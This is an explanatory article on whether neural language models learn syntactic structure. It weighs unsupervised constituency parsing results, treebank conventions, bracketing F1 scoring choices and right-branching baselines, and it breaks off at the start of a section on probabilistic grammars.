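# Whether Neural Language Models Learn Syntactic Structure: What Unsupervised Parsing Scores Show

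## Constituents, treebanks and the claim in dispute

Unsupervised constituency parsing works out the tree structure of sentences from raw text, with no example trees to learn from. Linguists hold that the words in a sentence form groups, which combine into larger groups, and a tree diagram records this nesting. Since 2017, several research teams have derived sentence trees from the numbers inside neural language models, which are programs that learn to predict words from other words. These trees partly agree with the ones that trained annotators draw. Some researchers read the agreement as a sign that the models have learned syntax, the rules by which words combine into sentences. Others attribute much of it to how researchers extract and score the trees.

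*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) points out that collections of hand-drawn trees are expensive to build and that each serves only one language and subject area. A parser that needed none would help with the many languages that lack them. Unsupervised parsing also bears on an older theoretical question, whether children need innate knowledge to learn a grammar. According to the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which linguists associate with Noam Chomsky, they do, because the speech they hear contains too little information to determine one. A machine that acquired grammar from strings of words alone would be evidence on that question.

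### Constituents and how linguists find them

A constituent is a group of adjacent words that behaves as a unit. In "the dog chased a cat", the groups "the dog", "a cat" and "chased a cat" are constituents, but "dog chased" is not. Linguists test whether a group is a constituent by altering the sentence and checking whether the result is still grammatical.

Substitution replaces a group of words with a short stand-in. In "the dog chased a cat", "it" can replace "the dog" or "a cat", and "did so" can replace the verb and its object, "chased a cat". This shows that each of the three groups is a unit. English has no stand-in for "dog chased".

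The movement test places the group elsewhere in the sentence. "It was a cat that the dog chased" is grammatical, whereas "it was chased a that the dog cat" is not. A question with a short answer ("What did the dog chase?" "A cat.") is a similar test, which an online syntax textbook from the University of Pennsylvania treats as substitution followed by movement.

Coordination joins the group to another of its kind with "and", as in "the dog chased a cat and a squirrel". It is the least reliable test, because speakers also accept "the dog chased and the boy caught a cat", which would make "the dog chased" a unit even though it fails the other tests. For reasons like this, eCampusOntario's *Syntax*, another teaching text, lists replacement, movement, clefts (the "it was ... that" pattern) and answers to questions as its basic tests and treats coordination separately.

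In the Pennsylvania textbook, a string that passes a constituent test is a constituent, but a string that fails one may or may not be. For example, "chased a cat" passes substitution but cannot be moved, since nobody says "chased a cat, the dog". Without the past tense, the phrase moves easily, as in "they said the dog would chase a cat, and chase a cat it will". The textbook therefore counts both versions as constituents and assumes that something other than constituency blocks the movement of "chased a cat", an assumption it compares to taking out a loan.

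A parser cannot identify constituents from a fixed list of phrases, because whether a string is a constituent depends on the sentence it appears in. The words "the dog" form a noun phrase in "the dog chased a cat", but not in "the dog from next door chased a cat", since "it from next door chased a cat" is ungrammatical. The noun phrase there is "the dog from next door".

A tree represents every constituent as a node, a point where branches join:

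```
            .
         /     \
       .         .
      / \       / \
   the  dog  chased  .
                    / \
                   a   cat
```

Brackets can show the same structure on one line. The table shows this tree beside two that anyone could draw without knowing English. A fully right-branching tree joins each word to everything after it, and a fully left-branching tree joins each word to everything before it.

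| Tree | Brackets | Groups of two or more words, leaving out the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Linguists' tree | ((the dog) (chased (a cat))) | the dog; chased a cat; a cat |
| Fully right-branching | (the (dog (chased (a cat)))) | dog chased a cat; chased a cat; a cat |
| Fully left-branching | ((((the dog) chased) a) cat) | the dog; the dog chased; the dog chased a |

The right-branching tree gets two groups out of three correct with no analysis at all. The left-branching tree gets one.

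### Treebanks

A treebank is a collection of sentences with trees drawn by human annotators. Researchers score a parser by comparing its output with the treebank's tree for each sentence, called the gold tree. For English they usually use the Penn Treebank, a corpus of American English. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the corpus at the end of the project's first phase, when the team had bracketed about 2.9 million words, roughly 1.06 million of them from Dow Jones newswire stories.

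A parser called Fidditch first proposed a partial tree for each sentence, leaving unattached any piece it could not place. The annotators then joined the pieces with a mouse. Marcus and colleagues found that annotators worked about 100 to 200 words an hour faster on simpler trees, so the team left out a lot of detail, most of all the internal structure of noun phrases. In one of their sample sentences, "Battle-tested industrial managers here" is a single flat group of four words.

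A parser that grouped "industrial managers" inside that phrase would be marked wrong because the gold tree has no such group, although many linguists would accept it. Klein and Manning (2002), in *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*, reported that their system lost precision by joining adjectives to nouns, which they considered generally correct. They called the treebank "a sometimes arbitrary or even inconsistent gold standard". Scores against gold trees therefore measure agreement with one project's analysis of English syntax, shaped by its conventions and budget.

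Papers often report scores on two portions of the treebank's Wall Street Journal material. Section 23 is the traditional test set for parsers trained on gold trees, and it contains sentences of every length. WSJ10 consists of the 7,422 sentences that have at most ten words after punctuation and null elements (the treebank's marks for unpronounced material) are removed. Short sentences are much easier to parse, so a score on one set is a poor guide to the score on the other. A five-word sentence has 14 possible binary trees (trees in which every node joins exactly two parts), a ten-word sentence has 4,862, and a twenty-word sentence has about 1.8 billion. In *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) derived trees from an ordinary language model, and the same method scored 60.1 on WSJ10 and 47.0 on section 23. These scores are bracketing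 F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of proposed constituents that are correct with the share of gold constituents found.

### Why English trees lean right and Japanese trees lean left

The head of a phrase is the word that determines what kind of phrase it is: the verb in "chased a cat", the preposition in "from next door". English usually puts the head early and lets the rest of the phrase follow. The rest can itself contain a phrase with an early head, and so the nesting piles up on the right. Japanese puts heads last, which piles it up on the left. The noun phrase "the dog that chased a cat" is a clean case, because in each language every join goes the same way:

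- English: (the (dog (that (chased (a cat)))))
- Japanese: (((neko o) oikaketa) inu), word for word "cat", object marker, "chased", "dog"

Right-branching trees fit whole sentences less well. In "the dog chased a cat", the right-branching tree misses only one unit, the subject "the dog", which is on the left of the correct tree.

Matthew Dryer, a linguist who compared word order in 625 languages, argued that languages tend to branch one way throughout. In *The Branching Direction Theory of Word Order Correlations Revisited*, he gives the explanation he had proposed, that sentences mixing the two directions are harder to process. Object-before-verb languages mostly place words like "from" after the noun, and verb-before-object languages mostly place them before it. In *Relationship between the Order of Object and Verb*, Dryer counts 984 languages with one of the four possible combinations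 of these orders, and 928 of them fit this pattern.

A language's lean toward right or left branching shows in the scores. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, list scores for mechanical right-branching and left-branching trees in eleven languages. On English, right-branching trees score 39.5 and left-branching trees 8.7. On Japanese, right-branching trees score 9.8 and left-branching trees 29.4. The choice of treebank also affects the scores. Korean is head-final like Japanese, yet its two scores in that list are almost equal (19.2 right, 18.5 left). On spoken Korean, *Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences* (2023) reports 7.6 for right-branching trees and 27.2 for left-branching trees.

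So a method that tends to produce right-branching trees, for whatever reason, will score reasonably well on English. Researchers knew this well before neural models became dominant. *Bootstrapping Structure using Similarity* reported that right-branching trees beat its learning systems by several measures on a mostly right-branching English corpus, and warned that the same trees would do badly on a language such as Japanese.

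### What a language model is trained to do

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. Given "the dog chased a", it spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters so that the word that actually came next, "cat", receives more. Over a text of *T* words, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

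Some models fill in blanked-out words instead of continuing the text, but in neither case does the objective refer to a tree.

There is still reason to expect a good predictor to contain something tree-like. To choose between "was" and "were" after "the dogs that chased the cat", a model has to connect the verb with "dogs" rather than the nearer noun "cat", which is easier if it treats "that chased the cat" as a unit. Whether a given model does this has to be tested. Earlier work found that networks that build trees as an internal step often do well at their task with trees that do not resemble the annotators'. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* takes this finding as a warning that good prediction and good parsing are different things.

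Attempts to induce grammar automatically go back decades. Klein and Manning set the modern benchmark in 2002 with an F1 of 71 on WSJ10, against 60 for right-branching trees. Their statistical model learned which sequences tend to occur in the same contexts as known constituents. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) began the neural revival, scoring 70.0 on the same sentences. Its network worked from the words themselves, whereas Klein and Manning had mostly given their system part-of-speech tags (noun, verb, determiner) from the treebank.

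### The argument from matching trees to grammar

Shen and colleagues concluded that their model "can discover the underlying syntactic structure" of sentences. Spelled out, the reasoning behind conclusions of this kind has four premises:

1. The model's training data contained only words, with no trees.
2. The trees derived from the model match gold trees better than simple baselines do.
3. The match comes from the model, and not from the procedure that extracts the trees, the scoring rules or the tuning.
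4. Such a match requires knowledge of grammar.

Therefore the model has learned grammar.

Few people contest premise 1 for the neural language models, but it covers only the training text. Someone may still have used gold trees to choose the models' settings.

Premise 2 depends on the baseline and the test set. Shen and colleagues stressed that their model scored 70.0 against 34.7 for random trees, but right-branching trees scored 61.7. On the standard English test set, which has sentences of all lengths, Yamaki and colleagues list the same model at 37.4, two points below right-branching trees. Many later systems beat right-branching trees easily, so premise 2 now holds for them, at least in English. The best English score in Yamaki and colleagues' comparison is 68.1, from their own system. That system is weak evidence about what an ordinary language model knows, because it is an explicit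 probabilistic grammar that also learned from paraphrases written by a large language model. Klein and Manning put less weight on beating right-branching trees. They wrote that right-branching "encodes a significant fact about English structure", and that a system could succeed to a degree without beating it. Their point is fair, but the experimenter builds that fact into the baseline, whereas a learner has to find it.

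The dispute concerns mainly premises 3 and 4. Against premise 3, Dyer and colleagues showed that a widely used procedure for turning a model's internal values into trees favours right-branching trees even when the values are random. English trees mostly branch right, so the model gets credit for syntax it may not have learned. Dyer and colleagues would accept a procedure with a directional bias if somebody specified how the learner acquires it, since children plausibly pick up the branching direction of their language early. Scoring conventions and tuning on labelled trees can also produce a match that does not come from the model.

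Premise 4 would be open to doubt even if the whole score came from the model. A rule that brackets "the" or "a" with the next word finds two of the three constituents in "the dog chased a cat", but it contains nothing that most linguists would call a grammar. A network can also parse accurately without showing other signs of grammatical knowledge. The 2026 work on token merging trained one network to imitate another's parses. The imitator parsed equally well, but its word representations, unlike the original's, did not cluster into categories such as noun and verb. Yamaki and colleagues similarly distinguish producing trees from having a grammar with reusable categories and rules, and they put recent parsers built on large language models in the first group.

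Even if a high score is evidence that a model has learned grammar, a low score would not show that it lacks grammar. Klein and Manning's system regularly differed from the treebank by grouping a modal verb with the main verb, as in "(will chase) a cat", and by attaching the possessive "'s" to the words after it. Linguists have defended both analyses of the possessive, so a learner that settled on the one the treebank doesn't use would lose points for a reasonable analysis.

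## How a bracketing score is computed and what to compare it with

Premise 2 of the argument, that a model's trees match gold trees better than simple baselines do, depends on one score, bracketing F1. The score is simple to compute, but papers differ in what they count, and those differences can change a baseline's score on the same test sentences by more than twenty points.

### Counting spans

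To score a tree, a program first lists its spans. A span is a group of adjacent words that the tree joins under one node. The program ignores any label on the node, such as "noun phrase", which is why papers call the result "unlabelled" F1. The usual practice is also to leave out single words and the whole sentence, since every tree contains those and no parser can get them wrong. If *P* is the set of spans in the parser's tree and *G* the set in the gold tree, then:

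- precision = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P*|, the share of the parser's spans that the gold tree also has
- recall = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|, the share of the gold spans that the parser found
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2|*P* ∩ *G*| / (|*P*| + |*G*|)

The right-branching tree for "the dog chased a cat" shares two of its three spans with the gold tree, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 67. The left-branching tree shares one of three, so its F1 is 33. If the program counted the whole sentence as a span, each tree would have one more match, and the scores would rise to 75 and 50.

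### The ceiling on binary trees

Most unsupervised parsers return only binary trees, but the Penn Treebank leaves many phrases flat. In the treebank's style, the tree for "she saw the big red dog" is (she (saw (the big red dog))). Leaving out the whole sentence, this tree has two spans, "saw the big red dog" and "the big red dog". A binary tree over *n* words always has *n* − 2 spans on the same count, so here it has four. At most two of them can be right, so the best possible scores are a precision of 50, a recall of 100 and an F1 of 67.

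The right-branching tree reaches that maximum with no analysis of the sentence. Four of the other 41 binary trees also reach it, including one that starts by grouping "the big", which few linguists would accept. Because the number of spans is fixed, a binary parser also cannot keep its precision up by leaving a phrase flat when its structure is uncertain.

Researchers measure the ceiling by splitting every flat phrase in the gold trees into pairs by some mechanical rule and scoring the result against the originals. Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, report ceilings of 84.3 for the standard English test set and 81.1 for Chinese. The split trees contain every gold span, so they lose points only on precision. The English figure implies that roughly a quarter of the spans in a perfect binary parse count as errors. A parser that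 scores 55 has therefore reached about two thirds of the ceiling.

Some papers avoid the ceiling by converting the gold trees to binary form before scoring. A perfect parser could then reach 100, but the gold trees now contain groups that no annotator drew. Whether a parser gets credit for "red dog" depends on how the conversion program splits flat phrases.

### One baseline, many scores

Papers report different scores for fully right-branching trees on the same sentences, even though these trees involve no training or randomness and their score should be constant. *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (Htut, Cho and Bowman, 2018) reports 61.7 on WSJ10 and 16.5 on the test set, while *Ordered Neurons* (2018) reports 56.6 and 39.8. Kim, Dyer and Rush report 39.5 on the test set, and *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues,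 2020) reports 35.8.

The choice can reverse a conclusion. PRPN, the network that Shen and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages 37.4 on the test set in Htut and colleagues' table, 21 points above right-branching trees. *Ordered Neurons* reprints the same 37.4 beside its own right-branching score, which is higher than PRPN's. Since the right-branching score changed and PRPN's did not, at most one of the two tables scores both in the same way.

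Punctuation accounts for most of the gap between 16.5 and 39.5. Every span in a right-branching tree ends at the last item in the sentence. If the full stop is kept, the spans for the example are "dog chased a cat .", "chased a cat .", "a cat ." and "cat .". The treebank attaches the full stop at the top of the tree, so the gold spans are still "the dog", "chased a cat" and "a cat". The right-branching tree now matches none of them, so its score falls from 67 to 0. If the whole sentence counts as a span, the score with the full stop is 22.

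*Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (2019) is the main example of a paper that scores this way. It presents DIORA, a network trained to reconstruct each word from the words around it. On the full test set, the paper keeps punctuation, converts the gold trees to binary form, and reports 16.5 for right-branching trees, which is below the 21.4 for random trees. DIORA averages 48.9, and a repair rule that always moves sentence-final punctuation to the top of the tree raises this to 55.7. The paper does not report a score for right-branching trees with the same repair, although in the example it would restore both of their matches.

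Kim, Dyer and Rush later rescored the trees from DIORA's best run by their own rules, which ignore punctuation. DIORA scored 58.9, close to its earlier 56.2, but the baseline rose to 39.5, so DIORA's lead shrank from 40 points to 19. The 19-point lead is still large, and it is the better estimate of what DIORA learned. Yet *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, from October 2026, still quotes 55.7 for DIORA and 16.5 for the baseline.

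The change is even greater for the network in *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Kim, Rush and colleagues, 2019), which builds a tree while it generates the words of a sentence. Under the paper's own rules it scores 40.7, against 34.8 for right-branching trees, a lead of about 6 points. Under DIORA's rules it scores 52.4 against 16.5, a lead of about 36. Kim and colleagues had looked through about twenty papers and found that "almost no two papers were identical in their setup", so they mainly compared systems they had run themselves.

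### Sentence length and averaging

A right-branching tree finds a constituent only if the constituent runs to the end of the sentence. Many do in short sentences, but in longer ones more are in the middle, so the score drops. Kim, Dyer and Rush break their test scores down by sentence length. Their system, the compound PCFG, is a grammar that gives each rule a probability, which a neural network sets separately for each sentence. They also retuned PRPN for parsing.

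| Trees | Up to 10 words | Up to 20 words | Up to 40 words | All sentences | All sentences, corpus-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 17.4 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Random | 31.8 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.4 |
| Right-branching | 58.5 | 49.8 | 41.6 | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| PRPN, retuned | 58.4 | 54.3 | 48.5 | 47.3 | 44.5 |
| Compound PCFG | 70.5 | 63.4 | 56.6 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
| Best possible binary trees | 82.1 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

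PRPN is no better than right-branching trees on sentences of up to ten words, but it leads by almost 8 points on the whole test set because its score falls more slowly as sentences get longer. Results for short sentences alone would not show this lead.

The last column shows the effect of averaging. Sentence-level F1 is the mean of the scores for each sentence. Corpus-level F1 pools all the spans and computes one score, so long sentences count more because they have more spans. Suppose a parser proposes 3 spans for a short sentence with 3 gold spans and gets 2 right. For a long sentence with 12 gold spans, it proposes 18 and gets 3 right. The sentences score 67 and 20, so the sentence-level F1 is 43. Pooled, the parser has 5 matches from 21 proposed spans and 15 gold ones, so the corpus-level F1 is 28. On real data the gap is smaller, around three points, and it explains why Li and colleagues,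 who use corpus-level F1, report 35.8 for right-branching trees. Kim, Dyer and Rush get 36.1 with corpus-level F1.

Practice has become more uniform since then. *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences among Sentences* (2024) reports sentence-level F1 on treebanks in ten languages, leaving out punctuation, single-word spans and the whole-sentence span. *Probability Distribution Collapse* (2025) also reports unlabelled sentence-level F1 on the Penn Treebank. The right-branching baseline for English scores computed this way is 39.5.

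### What each baseline controls for

Random trees show how much of a score comes from producing any well-formed tree, which is a little under 20 points on the English test set. Balanced trees, which split each group of words in half, do about as well. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020) reports 18.5 for balanced trees and 18.1 for random trees. On short sentences, balanced trees are harder to beat, scoring 43.4 on WSJ10 against 31.7 for random trees in *Ordered Neurons*. Right-branching trees show how much a parser could score by knowing only that English trees tend to branch to the right.

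None of these baselines tests whether the extraction procedure, rather than anything the model learned, produces the score. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* adds one that does. It extracts trees from XLNet, a pretrained language model, and from copies of the same network with random parameters. The trained network scores 40.1 and the untrained copies about 20, hardly more than random trees, so about 20 points come from training. That is better evidence for premise 3, at least for this model and this procedure, than the comparison with right-branching trees, which XLNet barely beats.

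One can also score a parser's output against right-branching trees, as if they were the gold standard. Kim, Dyer and Rush did this and got 28.4 for the compound PCFG. The gold trees themselves score 39.5, so the compound PCFG's trees are less right-branching than the treebank's, and its score of 55.2 against the gold trees cannot come from a general tendency to branch right. PRPN's trees, at 39.9, are closer to the right-branching baseline.

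### Scores by phrase type

A single F1 score doesn't show which constituents a parser finds. Many papers therefore report recall by phrase type, for example the percentage of gold noun phrases that appear as spans in the parser's tree. They cannot report precision this way because the parser's spans have no treebank labels. The figures below come from *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, except for the shares in the second column, which Kim, Dyer and Rush counted.

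| Phrase type | Share of gold constituents | Random | Right-branching | PRPN, retuned | Compound PCFG | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 38.5% | 23% | 24% | 59% | 74% | 56% |
| Verb phrase | 21.7% | 12% | 71% | 46% | 41% | 26% |
| Prepositional phrase | 14.6% | 18% | 42% | 57% | 68% | 38% |
| Subordinate clause | 4.8% | 8% | 68% | 50% | 56% | 35% |

The trained systems find noun phrases more easily than verb phrases, while right-branching trees match verb phrases more often. English verb phrases often run to the end of the sentence, so right-branching trees match 71% of them, whereas noun phrases can occur anywhere in the sentence. Kim, Dyer and Rush suggest that the trained systems have more trouble with verb phrases and subordinate clauses because these are usually longer than noun phrases.

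So when one of these systems beats right-branching trees, it does so mainly on noun phrases, the most common type, and does worse than they do on verb phrases. This matters for premise 4 because finding where a noun phrase starts and stops may take much less grammar than working out what belongs to a verb. But the pattern doesn't always hold. The parser in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (Cao, Kitaev and Klein, 2020) scores a span by altering the sentence, much as a linguist would, and using a neural model to judge whether the result is still grammatical. Its best run found 79% of noun phrases and 68% of verb phrases.

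Two parsers can also get nearly the same total score while finding different kinds of phrases. Kim, Rush and colleagues compared their network, which scored 40.7, with a version of PRPN that scored 41.2 under the same rules. Their network found 77% of verb phrases and 40% of noun phrases, while PRPN found 27% and 64%. Their network's pattern resembles that of a right-branching tree, and its trees score 68.3 when measured against right-branching trees. The totals alone don't show that its score depended far more than PRPN's on the tendency of English to branch right.

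Recall on rare phrase types can be misleading. Htut and colleagues point out that the test set contains only one interjection phrase, so every parser's recall on that type is either 0% or 100%.

### Disagreement with the treebank

Bracketing scores treat the gold tree as correct. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, raise the objection that unsupervised parsers may produce good trees that clash with treebank conventions. Klein and Manning's examples, such as the possessive "'s", show that this happens, but it is harder to determine how much of a low score it explains.

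F1 treats two kinds of error alike. A parser that groups "red dog" inside a flat "the big red dog" adds detail to the gold tree without contradicting it, and the binary ceiling already allows for errors of this kind. A parser that groups "dog chased" draws a crossing bracket, a span that overlaps a gold constituent without either containing the other, so the two trees cannot both be right.

Cao and colleagues sorted their parser's crossing brackets by the parts of speech involved. The most common pattern grouped a subject with its verb, as in "[they 're] squaring off". Others were "[in letters] to the agency" and "about [1,200 cars]", where the treebank has "about 1,200" as a unit. Someone could defend "about [1,200 cars]" because it passes some constituency tests, since "about them" is grammatical. "[in letters] to the agency" is much harder to defend because it separates the letters from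 their addressee. The five most common patterns make up only about 6% of the crossing brackets, so no short list of disputed conventions accounts for this parser's errors.

F1 can also exaggerate a disagreement, because it counts spans and a single parsing decision can change several of them. In one of Cao and colleagues' sample sentences, about two funds due to begin operating in March, a later version of the parser made one mistake, attaching the closing phrase, "subject to Securities and Exchange Commission approval", to the top of the tree instead of lower down. This produced four crossing brackets.

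One way around the problem is to accept every defensible tree. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* does this with an artificial grammar in which many sentences have more than one valid parse. It counts any tree the grammar allows as correct, and its model scores 93%, against 42% for the best trivial baseline. But the sentences have at most eight words, and the researchers wrote the grammar, so they could check every valid tree. Nobody has a complete list of the valid trees for English newspaper sentences. Shi and colleagues instead propose testing whether the trees help in a task such as machine translation. This doesn't depend on the treebank's conventions, but success would be ambiguous, since networks can do well at a task with trees that make no linguistic sense.

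If this objection excuses low scores, it is also a reason to discount high ones. Suppose some of the treebank's choices are conventions that don't follow from English grammar. A learner that knew the grammar perfectly, but nothing about the treebank, would disagree with some of those choices and score below the binary ceiling. If a parser scored higher than that learner, the extra points would have to come from something other than grammar, such as a researcher using gold trees to choose between versions of the parser. A gap of a few points between two parsers may likewise mean only that one happens to match more of the annotators' conventions.

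## How trees are obtained from models trained only on words

A language model outputs probabilities for words, but bracketing scores are computed on trees, so researchers need a procedure for getting a tree from the model. Premise 3 (that the match with gold trees comes from the model) depends on how much this procedure adds. Some teams read a tree off numbers inside a network. Others build a network or a grammar that must use trees to predict words, or alter a sentence and use a model to judge whether the result is still acceptable.

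### Distances between neighbouring words

PRPN computes a number for each gap between neighbouring words, called the syntactic distance. Suppose the gaps in "the dog chased a cat" have these values, invented for illustration:

the (1) dog (4) chased (3) a (1) cat

The tree-building procedure cuts the sentence at the largest value, which gives "the dog" and "chased a cat". It then cuts each piece at its largest value, which separates "chased" from "a cat" and produces the linguists' tree.

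PRPN learns its distances without being given the correct ones. As Htut and colleagues describe it, one part of the network computes the distances, another summarises the words so far, and a third uses the summary to predict the next word. A large distance reduces how much the words before it influence the summary. A large distance in an unhelpful place makes the next prediction worse, and training adjusts the distance along with the rest of the network. Each distance depends only on the words up to that point, so PRPN has to place a boundary between "dog" and "chased" before it processes "a cat".

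*Ordered Neurons* derives its distances from the memory of a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. In an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, a "forget gate" sets how much of each memory cell to erase at each new word. The paper's network, ON-LSTM, ranks the cells and ties their gates together, so that erasing one cell also erases those ranked below it. High-ranked cells can then hold information over long stretches, while low-ranked cells hold it for a word or two. Much of the memory should become useless when a long phrase ends, so the amount erased at each word can serve as a distance. ON-LSTM's trees average 47.7 on the English test set, but both PRPN and ON-LSTM used the cutting procedure that Dyer and colleagues found to favour right-branching trees.

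### The replication of PRPN

Shen and colleagues used two versions of PRPN, one with settings for language modelling and one with settings for parsing. Htut and colleagues found that the parsing experiments had no separate test data. Shen's team had trained the network on the words of the sentences it later parsed, as in older work on grammar induction, and had also tuned it on what was in effect the test set. The published score was therefore weak evidence of how well PRPN would parse new sentences.

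Htut and colleagues reran the original code without retuning it, five times per configuration. They trained it both on the whole Wall Street Journal corpus, as before, and with separate training, validation and test sections. The parsing version's best run scored 70.9 on WSJ10, in line with the original 70.0, but its average was 64.7. Training on the test sentences made almost no difference. On section 23, the parsing version averaged 26.4 with them and 26.2 without.

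The language-modelling version parsed better than the version tuned for parsing, scoring 70.5 on WSJ10 and 37.4 on section 23. It was a larger network, with word vectors four times as long, and it predicted words much better. With the same vocabulary, its perplexity was 61.4, against 92.8 for the other version. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as hard to guess, so lower is better.) Longer training on word prediction also helped parsing. The language-modelling version scored 33.4 on section 23 when the researchers stopped training at its best parsing score on the validation sentences, after about 13 passes through the text, and 37.4 when they stopped at its best word prediction, after about 65 passes.

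This is good evidence for premise 3, because the better trees came from better word prediction and not from tuning on trees. But the pattern didn't hold on every corpus. Htut and colleagues also trained PRPN on about 280,000 sentences from several genres, originally collected for the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. With this training data, the parsing version averaged as much as 38.3 and the language-modelling version 35.0, though one run of the latter reached 42.8, the highest score on section 23 in the study.

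Htut and colleagues concluded that PRPN was the first clear success among networks that learn trees as a by-product of another task. Earlier networks of this kind scored between 13 and 23 in the same comparison, where random trees scored 21. One of them produced almost purely left-branching trees. PRPN often identified a whole phrase but grouped the words inside it incorrectly. In one sample, it correctly bracketed "The entire Minoan civilization" but wrongly grouped "The entire Minoan" within it.

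Tuning may still matter in some cases, despite the replication's results. PRPN's score rose to 47.3 when Kim, Dyer and Rush retuned it on validation trees, though different scoring rules may account for part of the rise.

### Distances from pretrained transformers

PRPN and ON-LSTM contain parts that their designers added to encourage tree-like structure. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* applies the same idea to transformers, which have no such parts. The transformer is the design behind BERT, GPT-2 and today's large language models. It processes a sentence in layers, and each layer has several "attention heads". For every word, a head computes a set of weights that determine how much each word of the sentence contributes to that word's next representation. The distance between a word and its right-hand neighbour is:

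*dᵢ* = *f*(*g*(*wᵢ*), *g*(*wᵢ₊₁*))

Here *g* gives either a word's hidden vector or its attention weights at some layer, and *f* measures the difference between two of them. The assumption is that words in the same phrase have similar attention weights. The method then cuts the sentence at the largest distance, as before, but with a version of the procedure that favours neither branching direction. The network needs no further training, but the researchers used validation trees to choose the layer, head and measure. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads offers 348 combinations, counting the average of a layer's heads as another head.

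The paper covers eight models, a smaller and a larger version each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. The smaller BERT scores lowest, at 32.4, and the smaller XLNet's 40.1 is the highest. The researchers then added an optional term that favours right-branching trees:

*d̂ᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *λ* · mean(*d*) · (1 − (*i* − 1)/(*m* − 1))

where *m* is the number of gaps and *λ* is 1.5. The first gap gains one and a half times the average distance, the last gains nothing, and those between gain progressively less. Cuts near the start of the sentence therefore tend to come earlier. If a model gave every gap the same distance, and so contained no usable information, this term alone would produce the fully right-branching tree.

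With the term, all eight models score between 41.3 and 48.3, and XLNet again scores highest. Most of the gain is in verb phrases, where XLNet's recall rises from 26% to 50%, and subordinate clauses, where it rises from 35% to 62%. Its recall on noun phrases falls slightly. The paper concludes that the models don't properly capture the right-branching nature of English, at least as measured by this method. The fair comparison for XLNet's 48.3 is the term on its own, which scores only about 9 points lower.

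Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, applied the method, with the right-branching term, to single heads of BERT and RoBERTa. The best heads scored 39.5 and 39.6, at most a fraction of a point better than right-branching trees, though some heads were much better than those trees at finding noun phrases or prepositional phrases. BERT's 42.3 in the earlier paper came from averaging the heads of a layer, so information about phrases may be spread over several heads. Further training on an inference task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, raised the score of RoBERTa's best head to 44.0.

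Low scores here may partly reflect a crude distance measure. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* also replaces the fixed measure with a simple linear layer trained on gold trees. This method scores 65.1 with XLNet's best layer and 41.2 with a randomly initialised XLNet. It is no longer unsupervised parsing, and the added layer can reach 41.2 by learning from the trees without any pretraining. Still, the 24-point gap suggests that XLNet holds information about constituents that the fixed measures miss.

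### Networks that build the tree

The unsupervised recurrent neural network grammar, or URNNG, of Kim, Rush and colleagues generates a sentence and its tree together. It uses two operations on a stack, a list to which items are added and removed at one end. *Shift* generates the next word and puts it on the stack. *Reduce* takes the top two items off, combines them into one and puts that back. The linguists' tree for "the dog chased a cat" corresponds to this sequence:

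shift (the), shift (dog), reduce, shift (chased), shift (a), shift (cat), reduce, reduce, reduce

A sentence of *T* words always takes 2*T* − 1 steps. The network gives each step a probability that depends on all the earlier steps, and multiplying them gives *p*(*x*, *z*), the joint probability of the words *x* and the tree *z*. The training text contains only words, so the quantity to maximise is *p*(*x*), the sum of *p*(*x*, *z*) over every possible tree. Because each step depends on the whole history, computing this sum would take far too long. The team instead trained a second network, *q*, to propose likely trees for a sentence, and maximised a lower bound:

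log *p*(*x*) ≥ E_q[log *p*(*x*, *z*) − log *q*(*z* | *x*)]

The right-hand side is an average over the proposed trees, which the team estimated from eight samples per sentence.

URNNG's trees depend heavily on the design of *q*, which scores each span separately and so can't represent every pattern of trees. A more flexible network in its place always produced left-branching trees. URNNG scored 40.7 on text with punctuation, but without punctuation it did no better than right-branching trees.

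DIORA learns by reconstructing words, and during training it blends the possible trees instead of choosing one. It first works upwards, computing a vector for each span from the vectors of its two parts. A span such as "chased a cat" can divide in two places, so DIORA scores both divisions and blends the results according to the scores. It then works downwards, computing a vector for the context of each span, and is trained to predict each word from its context vector. Training raises the scores of divisions that help with this prediction. After training, the parse is the tree with the highest total score.

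### Grammars with probabilities

A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, is a set of rules for rewriting symbols, each with a probability. The grammars in this line of work have three kinds of rule:

- *S* → *A* starts a sentence with a phrase symbol *A*.
- *A* → *B C* divides a phrase into two parts.
- *T* → *w* turns a word-class symbol *T* into a word *w*.

The probability of a tree *t* is the product of the probabilities π of the rules it uses, and the probability of a sentence *x* is the sum over all trees that produce it:

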